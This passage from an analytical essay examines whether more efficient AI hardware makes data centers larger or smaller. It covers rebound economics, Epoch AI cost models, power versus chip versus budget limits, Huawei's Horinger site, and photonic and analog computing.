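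Buyers of the same technology also choose very different sizes. The Italian energy company Eni has a machine with the same type of chip as El Capitan, and TOP500 (2026) lists it at 8.7 megawatts. KAIROS, a university machine in Toulouse, needs about 42 kilowatts and does 73 billion operations per joule, the highest efficiency in the ranking. It is almost three times as fast as Roadrunner, which in 2008 used 60 times as much power and took up 6,000 square feet.

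Performance that once set records has moved to smaller machines before. In the late 1980s a company called Ardent sold about 2,000 machines, each roughly as fast as a decade-old Cray-1. Bell reports that together they did more computation per month than all of Cray's supercomputers. The last of Cray's single-memory line did 60 billion operations per second in 1995 and cost almost $40 million. By 2014 a $100 board could do 100 billion per second on 5 watts. The history of supercomputers best fits the third view, in which the frontier stays large while older capabilities get small.

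### Why the plateau of the 2010s ended

In the 2010s, efficiency did hold the data center industry's total electricity use nearly level. The standard evidence is *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020), the source of the first section's figures for 2010 to 2018.

Official statistics on data-center electricity did not exist, so researchers had to use models, according to AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020). Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* describes a review of 258 estimates that found only two research groups with credible global models, and those two disagree. For 2020, *How much energy do data centers use?* cites 196 terawatt-hours from Masanet's group and 400 from the other.

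Later data support a plateau that ended around 2017. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* puts global data center electricity use at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, after growth of 12 percent a year since 2017. That rate implies about 190 terawatt-hours in 2017, close to the 193 that Masanet's group estimated for 2010.

Part of the saving could happen only once. Koomey and colleagues noted in 2011 that typical business servers came close to full load only 5 to 15 percent of the time. Companies that moved their work to shared, busier machines got more computation from each joule without better chips, but machines that are already busy, as AI training clusters are from the start, have no idle time left to fill. Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020) calls for stronger energy standards and more research on new computing technology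 to extend the trend.

Demand also changed. Rottenberg and colleagues attribute the growth after 2017 to cloud computing, online media, social networks and AI. AI can hardly have been the main cause at first, because the growth began five years before ChatGPT was released.

The plateau in total electricity use is a counterexample to the idea that efficiency always raises energy use. But it is little evidence about the largest facilities, because the total can stay level while operators close thousands of small server rooms and move the work to a few very large sites.

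### Government machines as a guide to commercial AI

Supercomputing is no longer part of the industry's main growth. Only 27 machines in the November 2026 ranking are new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever, and the top ten did not change. Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centers are taking the new hardware. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose only 4.4 percent in six months.

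The split comes mostly from differences in spending. xAI reportedly spent about $7 billion on the 300-megawatt version of Colossus, which cost about 12 times as much as El Capitan and needed about 10 times as much power. Colossus needed roughly 43 watts per $1,000 spent, close to El Capitan's 50. Governments could build at that scale only by giving up other things. The Next Platform guesses that two AI-scale machines planned for US laboratories will cost $10 billion together, more than the entire 2025 budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science ($8.24 billion). It expects the government to rent part of their capacity instead of buying the machines.

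Government machines are a poor guide to how fast AI facilities will grow, because a weapons laboratory does not earn more when its computer gets faster, while an AI company hopes that a better model will pay for the next site. The record of government machines is more useful for judging what would happen if that hope failed and budgets stopped growing. Watts per dollar rose by only about 3 percent a year between Jaguar and El Capitan, so with level budgets the largest machines would have stayed about the same size.

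The drop in size after SAGE is the best precedent for a new technology making the largest computers small. It lasted because designers at the time could not get much more speed by adding hardware. AI training already spreads across 100,000 chips or more, so a new computing technology would probably repeat that drop only if its processors were much harder to combine than today's chips.

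## Which efficiency gains make a facility smaller

A better chip can reduce the electricity used per operation, the hardware price per operation, or both. On a fixed budget, cheaper chips make a site larger. Chips that only save energy make it smaller, unless the developer raises its budget or was already short of electricity. The size of each effect depends on how a data center's cost is split between power and chips.

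### What a one-gigawatt site costs

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a cost model of a typical US site with one gigawatt of computing equipment. Such a site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. To add these together, Epoch AI converts construction costs into yearly payments that include the cost of capital. Each dollar spent on servers or networking becomes 24 cents a year, while each dollar spent on buildings becomes 13 cents because buildings last longer. The total is $8.5 billion a year, and servers account for 60 percent of it.

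| Cost | Up front | Per year | Share of yearly cost | Depends mostly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% | Chips |
| Networking inside the site | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% | Chips |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment, substations and outside cables | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% | Watts |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | 7% | Watts |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, water and land | – | $0.3 billion | 4% | Both |

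The electricity bill is small. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity on average, that cooling and other overhead add 14 percent, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. Under these assumptions, the facility uses 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $590 million. theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat* cites a separate estimate for a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s, in which energy is about 9 percent of the cost over four years.

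Other estimates of the up-front cost differ mainly in the price of hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for hardware and $14 billion for everything else. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein, whose breakdown implies about $20 billion for hardware and $15 billion for the rest. Nvidia's estimate is $50 to $60 billion, which Bernstein thinks anticipates more expensive future chips.

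Electricity costs scale with watts. Most of the building does too, because operators have to size cooling and power equipment for the load. Epoch AI prices construction by the megawatt. Servers and networking scale with the number of chips, because a developer would have to buy each chip even if it used no electricity.

In Epoch AI's model, costs that scale with watts make up about 28 percent of the total. The hardware prices in the other two breakdowns would put the share between about 24 and 33 percent. Counting everything except servers as scaling with watts gives 40 percent, a reasonable upper bound. The share is much lower when a developer puts new chips in a building it has already paid for, because only the electricity bill can then fall, and it is about a tenth of the remaining costs.

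### Why elastic demand is not enough

In the one-cost formula from the first section, energy was the only expense, and better efficiency raised energy use whenever the elasticity of demand exceeded 1. Suppose instead that costs tied to energy make up a share s of the cost of an operation. If energy efficiency improves by a factor g and nothing else changes, the cost per operation becomes

(1 − s) + s/g

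of what it was. For a small gain, the rest takes three steps. A 1 percent improvement in energy efficiency lowers the cost of an operation by s percent. Buyers respond by using e × s percent more operations, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Each operation takes 1 percent less energy, so total energy use rises only if e × s is greater than 1, or

e > 1/s

The rebound is e × s, where e is the elasticity. Energy use rises only if e is above 2.5 when s is 0.4, or above 10 when s is 0.1.

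The elasticity must be even higher for large gains to raise total energy use, because energy's share of the cost shrinks as energy efficiency improves. If s starts at 0.4, energy accounts for only 6 percent of an operation's cost after a tenfold gain, so further savings hardly lower the price. The elasticity would have to be above 5.2 for total energy use to rise over the whole tenfold gain.

Wiesner and colleagues say direct rebound requires efficiency to improve and demand for computing to be elastic. The cost share, s, matters just as much. Demand with an elasticity of 1.5 is elastic, but if s is 0.4, the rebound is only 60 percent, so energy use still falls.

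Measured elasticities are far below these thresholds. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), which applies a similar analysis to cryptocurrency mining, collects three estimates from cloud computing. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya put the elasticity at 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. A newer study found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of rented machines, and a third found about 0.5. With s between 0.1 and 0.4, these estimates imply a rebound of 5 to 48 percent from energy savings alone.

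Demand for AI models may be similar. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. It found that demand was inelastic overall, but that total use rose sharply for some very cheap, fast models. The models differ in quality as well as price, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of price.

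None of these studies covers frontier training, where demand could be much more elastic. At an elasticity of 2.5, a developer would nearly triple its training budget if the cost of compute halved. Developers have tripled their budgets before, but they had many reasons to do so besides cheaper compute.

### Three kinds of better hardware

The cases below assume that the yearly budget stays the same, which is equivalent to an elasticity of 1. They also assume an s of 0.4, with servers making up the other 60 percent of costs, and that a developer can combine any number of chips without losing efficiency.

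| What improves | Compute on the same budget | Power on the same budget | Budget needed to keep power constant | Power for a run of fixed size and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Energy per operation falls tenfold | 1.56× | 0.16× | 6.4× | 0.1× |
| (b) Server cost per operation halves | 1.43× | 1.43× | 0.7× | 1× |
| (c) Both improve for a year at recent rates | 1.45× | 1.04× | 0.96× | 0.71× |

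In case (a), a new chip has the same price and speed as the old one but needs a tenth of the energy. The cost per operation falls to 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64, so the same money buys 1.56 times as much compute. Total power use falls by 84 percent, to 1.56 × 0.1 = 0.156 of its original level. A one-gigawatt site becomes a 156-megawatt site with 56 percent more chips.

To keep using a gigawatt, the developer would have to buy ten times as many chips. In Epoch AI's model, servers and networking would then cost about $240 billion instead of $24 billion. But if energy efficiency improves by only 40 percent and chip prices stay the same, a 24 percent larger budget is enough to keep the site at full power. Spending on the leading AI supercomputers grew by 90 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, so these supercomputers would have kept growing even if chips had become more efficient without becoming cheaper.

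In case (b), servers cost half as much per operation but use the same energy. The total cost per operation falls to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the same money buys 1.43 times as much compute. Because each operation takes as much energy as before, power also rises by 43 percent. Any positive elasticity makes the site larger. At an elasticity of 0.5, the lowest of the cloud estimates, power would still rise by about 20 percent.

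Server costs could halve without any technical progress. In Bernstein's breakdown, Nvidia's gross profit is about 29 percent of the cost of an AI data center, or half the cost of the computing hardware. A price war that eliminated this profit would produce case (b). Companies that design their own chips already avoid paying part of this profit. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google pays the chip's procurement cost rather than a market price.

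Longer-lasting servers have the same effect. Epoch AI calculates that its gigawatt site would cost about $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted seven years, and $13 billion if it lasted three. A developer spending $8.5 billion a year could therefore have a site about a fifth larger than that with seven-year equipment, or about a third smaller with three-year equipment.

But on a constant budget, cheaper servers can enlarge a site only up to a limit, because the developer would still have to pay for buildings, networking and electricity even if the servers were free. With an s of 0.4, the site could grow to at most 2.5 times its original power.

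### When chips improve in both ways

Real chips usually improve in both ways. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation. The energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI. If the cost of whole servers falls as quickly as that of the chips in them, the cost per operation after a year is

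0.6/1.49 + 0.4/1.4 = 0.69

Each year, the same budget buys 1.45 times as much compute. Dividing by the 1.4-fold gain in energy efficiency gives a 4 percent rise in power. After five years at these rates, the site would draw about 19 percent more power and provide more than six times as much compute.

It is uncertain whether power rises or falls each year. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar is 36 to 66 percent a year, which would put the yearly change in power between a 2 percent fall and a 10 percent rise. Performance per dollar also improves unevenly. It hardly changed between early 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

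In case (c), the elasticity needed for power to rise drops to about 0.9, so the one-cost formula is a fair approximation. It works because hardware prices and energy use have fallen at similar rates, and it would fail badly for a technology that improved only one of them.

On a fixed budget, power rises if a dollar buys more watts of servers than before and falls if it buys fewer, regardless of s. At recent rates, a dollar buys about 6 percent more watts each year, so power rises.

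A developer can end up with a larger site because its chips are worse. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives figures for two systems on sale at the same time. An Nvidia rack with 72 chips costs about $2.6 million and draws 145 kilowatts, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 costs about $8 million and draws 600 kilowatts. A hardware budget of $5.6 billion would buy about 310 megawatts of Nvidia racks or 420 megawatts of Huawei's machines. The Huawei site would draw a third more power but do about 30 percent less training computation, if memory speed limits both machines in the way ChinaTalk assumes.

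Watts per dollar changes by only a few percent a year, so budget growth accounts for nearly all the rise in power at the leading AI supercomputers. Training budgets have grown even faster than spending on those machines. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs grew 3.5 times a year and training compute 5 times. Most of the increase in compute therefore came from higher spending, although each dollar also bought about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before.

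The last column of the table matters more to anyone looking for hidden sites. Only energy savings reduce the power a given run needs, regardless of what the largest developers do with their own savings.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Case (a) assumes that the whole site becomes ten times as efficient, not just its graphics chips. Epoch AI estimates that these chips account for about 41 percent of a site's peak power. Other parts of the servers use about 22 percent, networking and other computing equipment 9 percent, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses the rest. If only the graphics chips became ten times as efficient, and cooling fell in line with the heat, the site would still need 48 percent of the old energy per operation. On a fixed budget, power would fall by 39 percent instead of 84 percent. Even if the graphics chips used no energy, the site would be only 2.3 times as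 efficient.

Chip prices may also rise, because a seller whose chip saves customers money can charge more for it. In case (a), servers could become 60 percent more expensive before customers lost the whole benefit. At that price, the budget would buy no extra compute, and power would fall by the full 90 percent. The seller would keep the savings, so the size of the site would also depend on how the seller used them.

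Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Memory made up 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips by early 2026, up from 52 percent two years earlier, according to Epoch AI. A shortage that made servers more expensive would be case (b) in reverse, because the same money would buy a smaller site.

Electricity prices have a limited effect on s, the share of costs that scale with watts. theCUBE Research cites published business rates of about €75 per megawatt-hour in Finland and €255 in Ireland. At the Irish rate, the electricity bill in Epoch AI's model would rise to about $2.1 billion a year and s would reach 0.39, just below the upper bound of 0.4. A large buyer would probably negotiate a lower rate.

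The assumption most likely to fail is that money limits the size of the site. Some developers can pay for more chips than they can power. Suppose a developer can afford a three-gigawatt site but can get only one gigawatt of power. If its hardware becomes ten times as energy efficient and chip prices stay the same, its full budget now buys 4.7 times as much compute as the old site had, and running it takes only 470 megawatts. After such a large gain, the developer would still need the full gigawatt only if it could have afforded more than 6.4 gigawatts before.

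After an ordinary year's improvement of 40 percent, money for 1.24 gigawatts would have been enough, so developers who are even slightly short of power will use the whole gain for more compute. Waiting for a grid connection can cost far more than the electricity. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. At the rates in Epoch AI's model, electricity for a site of that size would cost about $59 million a year. A developer facing such a delay would value energy-saving chips mainly because it could install more of them without waiting for another connection.

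## Whether money, chips or electricity limits the largest sites

A developer with more chips than it can power will use all the power its grid connection can supply, however efficient the chips are. More efficient chips then add compute but save no electricity, so the rebound is exactly 100 percent, provided the extra compute is worth the price of the new chips.

### Refitting a one-gigawatt site

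Suppose a company has filled a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment. Two years later it can buy chips that are twice as efficient, about what a 40 percent yearly gain would produce, and servers still cost the same per watt. In Epoch AI's cost model from the previous section, replacing the servers and networking would cost $24 billion, and the company would keep $14 billion worth of buildings, cooling and power equipment. Alternatively, it could leave the old chips running and build a second site.

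| Choice | Total compute | Power | Up-front cost | Yearly cost per unit of added compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old chips | 1 | 1 GW | – | – |
| Refit the site | 2 | 1 GW | $24 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Keep the site and build a second | 3 | 2 GW | $38 billion | $4.3 billion |

Refitting a site costs more per unit of added compute than building a new one, because the company scraps working chips. Refitting becomes cheaper only when new chips are about 3.1 times as efficient as the old ones. If efficiency improves 40 percent a year, that takes nearly three and a half years, or less if the company can sell its old chips. Until then, a company that can find another gigawatt should build there, which doubles its power use.

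The result depends on what an empty site costs. In *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote with Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive put it at about $40 billion per gigawatt, nearly three times Epoch AI's figure. At that price, refitting would break even with chips only twice as efficient. Huang was arguing that a rival's chips would be too expensive even if free, so he had a reason to choose a high number.

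New servers may also cost more per watt. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, guesses that Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips could cost nearly five times as much per watt as the previous Blackwell generation, because Nvidia tends to price chips by their value to the buyer. Servers for one gigawatt would then cost about $105 billion instead of $21 billion, and few owners would refit their sites early.

Refitting an older building may also require new cooling pipes and pumps, which the $24 billion doesn't include. According to Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, Blackwell sites still cool about a fifth of their capacity with air, while Vera Rubin systems use only liquid. With the new cooling, total site power falls from 1.25 to 1.1 times the power of the computing equipment. A 1,250-megawatt grid connection that used to support 1,000 megawatts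 of computing equipment could support 1,136.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory did a refit like this in 2012, when it turned the supercomputer Jaguar into Titan. Engineers kept the 200 cabinets and filled them with new boards that included GPUs. Titan was about ten times as fast as Jaguar but used only 8.2 megawatts, up from 7.

AI companies have more often put new chips in new buildings. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview with the analyst Jeremie Eliahou, says Meta dropped its old data center design as it moved to liquid-cooled GPUs. Meta now also builds temporary, tent-like structures that it aims to finish in six months. SpaceXAI built Colossus 2 for newer chips and kept Colossus 1 in use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up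 to $15 billion a year. At those prices, an owner has little reason to scrap old chips if it can still find power elsewhere for new ones.

### The case that electricity is the limit

Developers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, wait up to seven years for power, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS considers access to advanced chips a secondary concern because the largest cloud companies cannot power all the chips they already have. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company was short of powered buildings to plug its chips into.

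The magazine Works in Progress points out that the United States is not short of energy as such. Before anyone can connect a data center or power plant, grid operators have to study how it will change the flow of power, and they have a long backlog of these studies. The median wait to connect a power plant was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55 months.

Part of the backlog is projects that nobody will build. According to TBPN Digest, AI companies have requested roughly a terawatt of US grid connections. That is about ten times the 100 gigawatts that Ostrovsky says US AI data centers could need by 2030 if current trends continue. Most of the requests must therefore be duplicate or speculative, but they still lengthen the queue.

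New power plants will not quickly ease the limits on electricity supply. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expects the United States to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas generation a year in 2026 and 2027. Local politics may slow developers further. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, predicts that the 2026 elections will push developers to less suitable places and make them wait longer for electricity.

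Many developers now plan to generate power on site, mostly with gas. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site generating equipment. The orders show that developers can't get enough power from the grid in time and have found another way to get it.

Nvidia markets its chips on the assumption that customers are short of power. Huang told his audience that "once you build it, you are power limited". Nvidia therefore advertises revenue per megawatt and claims that a new generation of chips can bring in five times as much revenue from the same power. It also says that owners of a 500-megawatt site can fit up to 30 percent more GPUs by running each one at its most efficient setting instead of full speed. These claims are mainly about serving customers, but a developer could use the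 same megawatts for training.

Nvidia probably wouldn't build its sales pitch around revenue per gigawatt if its customers didn't care about power. But the measure also suits a company that sells expensive, efficient chips because, as Lockwood objects, it leaves out what the buyer has to invest. A customer short of money would care more about revenue per dollar.

### The case that companies can buy their way out

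Epoch AI's December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky gives one of the main reasons, which is that energy costs so much less than hardware that a company able to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

In the cost model, a gigawatt of servers and networking costs $5.8 billion a year even when it sits in storage. In use, it needs about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, including cooling. The owner could therefore pay 80 cents per kilowatt-hour more than the usual 8 cents before leaving the chips idle became the better choice. Tripling the price of electricity would raise the total cost of the site by only 14 percent.

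xAI did pay more to avoid waiting. It rented gas generators for its Memphis site at a much higher unit cost than a large power plant's, according to CSIS. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days this way. She also mentions a cheaper possibility. If data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down when demand peaks, the grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. Operators would already be doing this if it were easy, as she acknowledges.

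Companies have also built the largest data centers quickly, going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI measures from the start of land clearing or construction. The figure therefore excludes any years a developer had already spent waiting for a grid connection, as well as projects that never got one.

OpenAI's total capacity is better evidence, since it reflects delays of every kind. It grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI would not have tripled its capacity two years in a row if it could not get power, though it might have grown even faster with easier power connections.

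The two sides are partly talking about different things. Electricity limits a site that has used up its connection, and a long wait for a connection can delay the next site or move it to another state. But the record for power at a single site has kept rising quickly, so electricity has not yet stopped the largest sites from growing, though it may later. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts, while a frontier training run could need 10 by the end of the decade. She expects companies to link several data centers if training runs need that much power.

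### Chips and memory in 2026

Chips were scarce in 2026 as well. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 percent by May, and it suspects that demand from Anthropic and OpenAI caused the increase. The price increase alone doesn't establish whether chips or power were short, because customers rent chips already installed in powered buildings, and a shortage of either would raise the price.

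The number of chips waiting for a building would be more informative. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Around 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late 2025 it took weeks. This drop doesn't fit a general backlog of chips waiting for power, although CoreWeave may have secured more power than Microsoft had.

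Memory prices are better evidence of what limits the largest sites. Lockwood notes that they rose after Microsoft built its Blackwell site, and memory is now the largest component cost of AI chips. If electricity were the only limit, developers would have less reason to bid up the price of parts. Manufacturers evidently could not make enough memory to meet demand.

Chip production may limit the leading developers more in a few years than it does now. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total tripled each year, they would have about 80 percent within five years, according to Epoch AI. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips.

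### Huawei's site at Horinger

China has already run into this limit. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs and found that people "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025). If electricity were the main limit everywhere, China should have the largest AI data centers.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest sites. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the cooling units on each building and worked out how much heat these could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of them showed signs of operation, such as blurred fans and cars parked outside.

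Cottier and Bye infer from Huawei's sales that those three buildings hold about 113,000 Huawei chips. Together the chips have the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has nearly 14 times as much.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's computing equipment now uses 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt, which together give it 14 times the capacity. With equally efficient chips, Horinger would have about 18 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 instead of 7 percent, so most of the gap comes from the difference in power.

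Huawei could not close that gap by putting all its chips in one place. By the end of March 2026 it had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, the main chip at Horinger. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, or 62 percent of Colossus 2, and would need about 1.4 gigawatts. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

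Another site suggests that buildings and power are easier to get in China than chips. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that the company has switched on part of the site and runs several clusters of 10,000 chips each. At Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, each cluster needs 15 megawatts, and using the full gigawatt would take about 665,000 chips.

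A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is a large part of Huawei's problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this type as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

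Huawei can partly make up for its weaker chips by using more electricity. The next building at Horinger is due in early 2028 and will use newer Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI projects that it will add 63 percent to the combined power of the four earlier buildings but only 36 percent to their computing capacity. DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at its site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Where power is plentiful, developers can accept the larger sites that weaker chips require.

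### What each limit predicts

The table shows the effect of doubling energy efficiency while the limit stays the same. The rows for money use the previous section's assumption that 40 percent of costs scale with watts.

| What is limited | What the new chips are like | Compute | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Twice the computing per watt | 2× | 1× |
| Number of chips | Twice as fast, same power each | 2× | 1× |
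| Number of chips | Same speed, half the power each | 1× | 0.5× |
| Money | Same price and speed, half the power | 1.25× | 0.63× |
| Money | Half the price per operation as well | 2× | 1× |

Electricity limits the owner of a full US site until it can get a larger connection or generate more power itself. Chip supply limits Huawei and the Chinese developers that depend on it. Money limits universities and government laboratories, but it matters less at the top of the industry, where Epoch AI thought in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

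Both hardware and power limit the largest US developers when they plan a new site. They need enough chips and memory to fill it, and they need power by the time the chips arrive. Better efficiency makes a late grid connection less of a problem, because a developer can do more computing with the power it has. If the number of chips is the tighter limit, the site's power demand depends on how many watts each chip needs.

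The power used per chip at the leading AI supercomputers has been rising by about 25 percent a year, so a developer that got the same number of chips every year would still need more power each year. Total power use would fall only if manufacturers started selling chips that used less power without being much faster or cheaper, and developers could not get enough extra chips to use up the power saved.

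## What photonic, analog and other new hardware would change

New kinds of hardware might produce chips that save power without being much faster or cheaper. Companies are trying to compute with light, memory cells and random electrical noise, and they promise to cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 10,000. The savings measured so far are much smaller, and most tests have run finished models rather than training new ones.

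### Computing with light

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers, called matrices. A photonic chip encodes the list in beams of light and sends them through optical components set to represent the matrix. Detectors then measure the result. The multiplication itself takes almost no energy, but the lasers, detectors and control circuits still need power. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) notes that most photonic networks repeatedly convert signals between light and electronics, which cancels much of the advantage.

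The American company Lightmatter built one of the most advanced photonic processors of 2025. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that a package of six chips did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts, with accuracy close to that of digital hardware. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 from 2022 does about 1.4 trillion at its peak, and its 700 watts include memory. The photonic package therefore used more energy per operation than a three-year-old GPU. A table in *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists it at 65.5 trillion operations per second per watt, but that number is the speed of the whole package. Lightmatter reports running trained models on it, but does not report training any.

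Single components look much more energy-efficient. *Scalable photonic reservoir computing for parallel machine learning tasks* reports 4.4 femtojoules per operation for one optical device, about 270 times less than Lightmatter's package. But some of these devices handle very few inputs. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted machine whose optical core has nine inputs and three outputs, while a layer of a large language model has around 10,000 inputs.

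The British company Lumai has a complete server that runs Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026) promises up to 90 percent lower energy use but gives no measurement to support this. The server is for running models, and Lumai recommends it mainly for the stage in which a model processes a long prompt.

### The largest model trained with light

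Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, used light for training. Developers normally train a network by passing its error back through the layers one at a time. Wang and colleagues used a method that multiplies the error by a fixed random matrix and sends the result to all layers at once. In their optical unit, tiny mirrors write the error onto a laser beam, a disordered material does the multiplication by scattering the beam, and a camera records the resulting pattern.

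Researchers used optical hardware to train a language model with 1.07 billion parameters, which they believe is by far the largest trained on unconventional hardware. Only 330 million of those parameters received the optical signal directly. Training took about 20 hours, compared with two for the usual method on the same setup, and the model wrote movie dialogue with little logical connection between the lines. By the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP, several billion times less than a frontier run of 10^26.

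The optical unit drew only 27 watts during training, but the computer beside it drew 474. On a different model, Wang and colleagues measured the whole system's energy use per training example. The usual method used 26.1 joules. The new algorithm used 21.6 on a GPU alone, and adding the optical unit cut that by about 9 percent, to 19.6. Most of the saving therefore came from the algorithm.

The unit is advertised as performing 1,500 trillion operations per second, but it performed only about 6 billion per second on the language task. It can handle lists of up to a million numbers, and the language model used about a thousand. Wang and colleagues expect much larger networks to make better use of it. In their tests, the optical method was faster than the usual one only for networks near the limit of the GPU's memory, and at the smallest of those sizes it was just 2 percent faster.

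### Memory that computes

A GPU uses a lot of energy fetching numbers from memory. Analog in-memory computing avoids this by doing matrix multiplication where the numbers are stored. Each cell in a grid stores one number of the matrix as an electrical conductance, a measure of how easily current flows (*ROMER*, 2026). The input arrives as voltages on the rows, and the total current in each column gives one number of the result.

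Analog computing grids produce analog outputs, which must be converted to digital form for the rest of the computer. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the energy used for conversion and calibration can offset the savings, especially if only part of a model fits on the grids.

Size is another problem. According to *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), the largest programmable chips of this kind hold fewer than 100 million parameters, so a frontier model with a trillion would need more than 10,000 of them. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a newer building block, made from flash memory, that fits 4.8 million parameters into a square millimeter. If designers could fill whole chips at that density, about 260 chips as large as an H100's processor would hold the same model. That density is for one component, and it doesn't show how much energy a complete system would use.

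Training is harder than running a finished model because every training step changes the stored numbers. Flash cells are slow to rewrite and wear out, typically after thousands of rewrites. *Physical Foundation Models* instead proposes building a single model permanently into hardware. That might make the model very cheap to run, but someone would first have to train it on other machines.

### Noise, spikes and superconductors

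Digital chips use energy to suppress the random jitter of electrons. Thermodynamic chips use the jitter to draw random samples, which some image generators need in large numbers. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) reports that a chip from the startup Normal Computing worked in its first test in August 2025. ARIA, a British government agency that funds the project, calls a 1,000-fold energy saving a target and says it is unclear how far the approach can scale. Normal Computing plans a chip for advanced video generation in late 2027 or early 2028.

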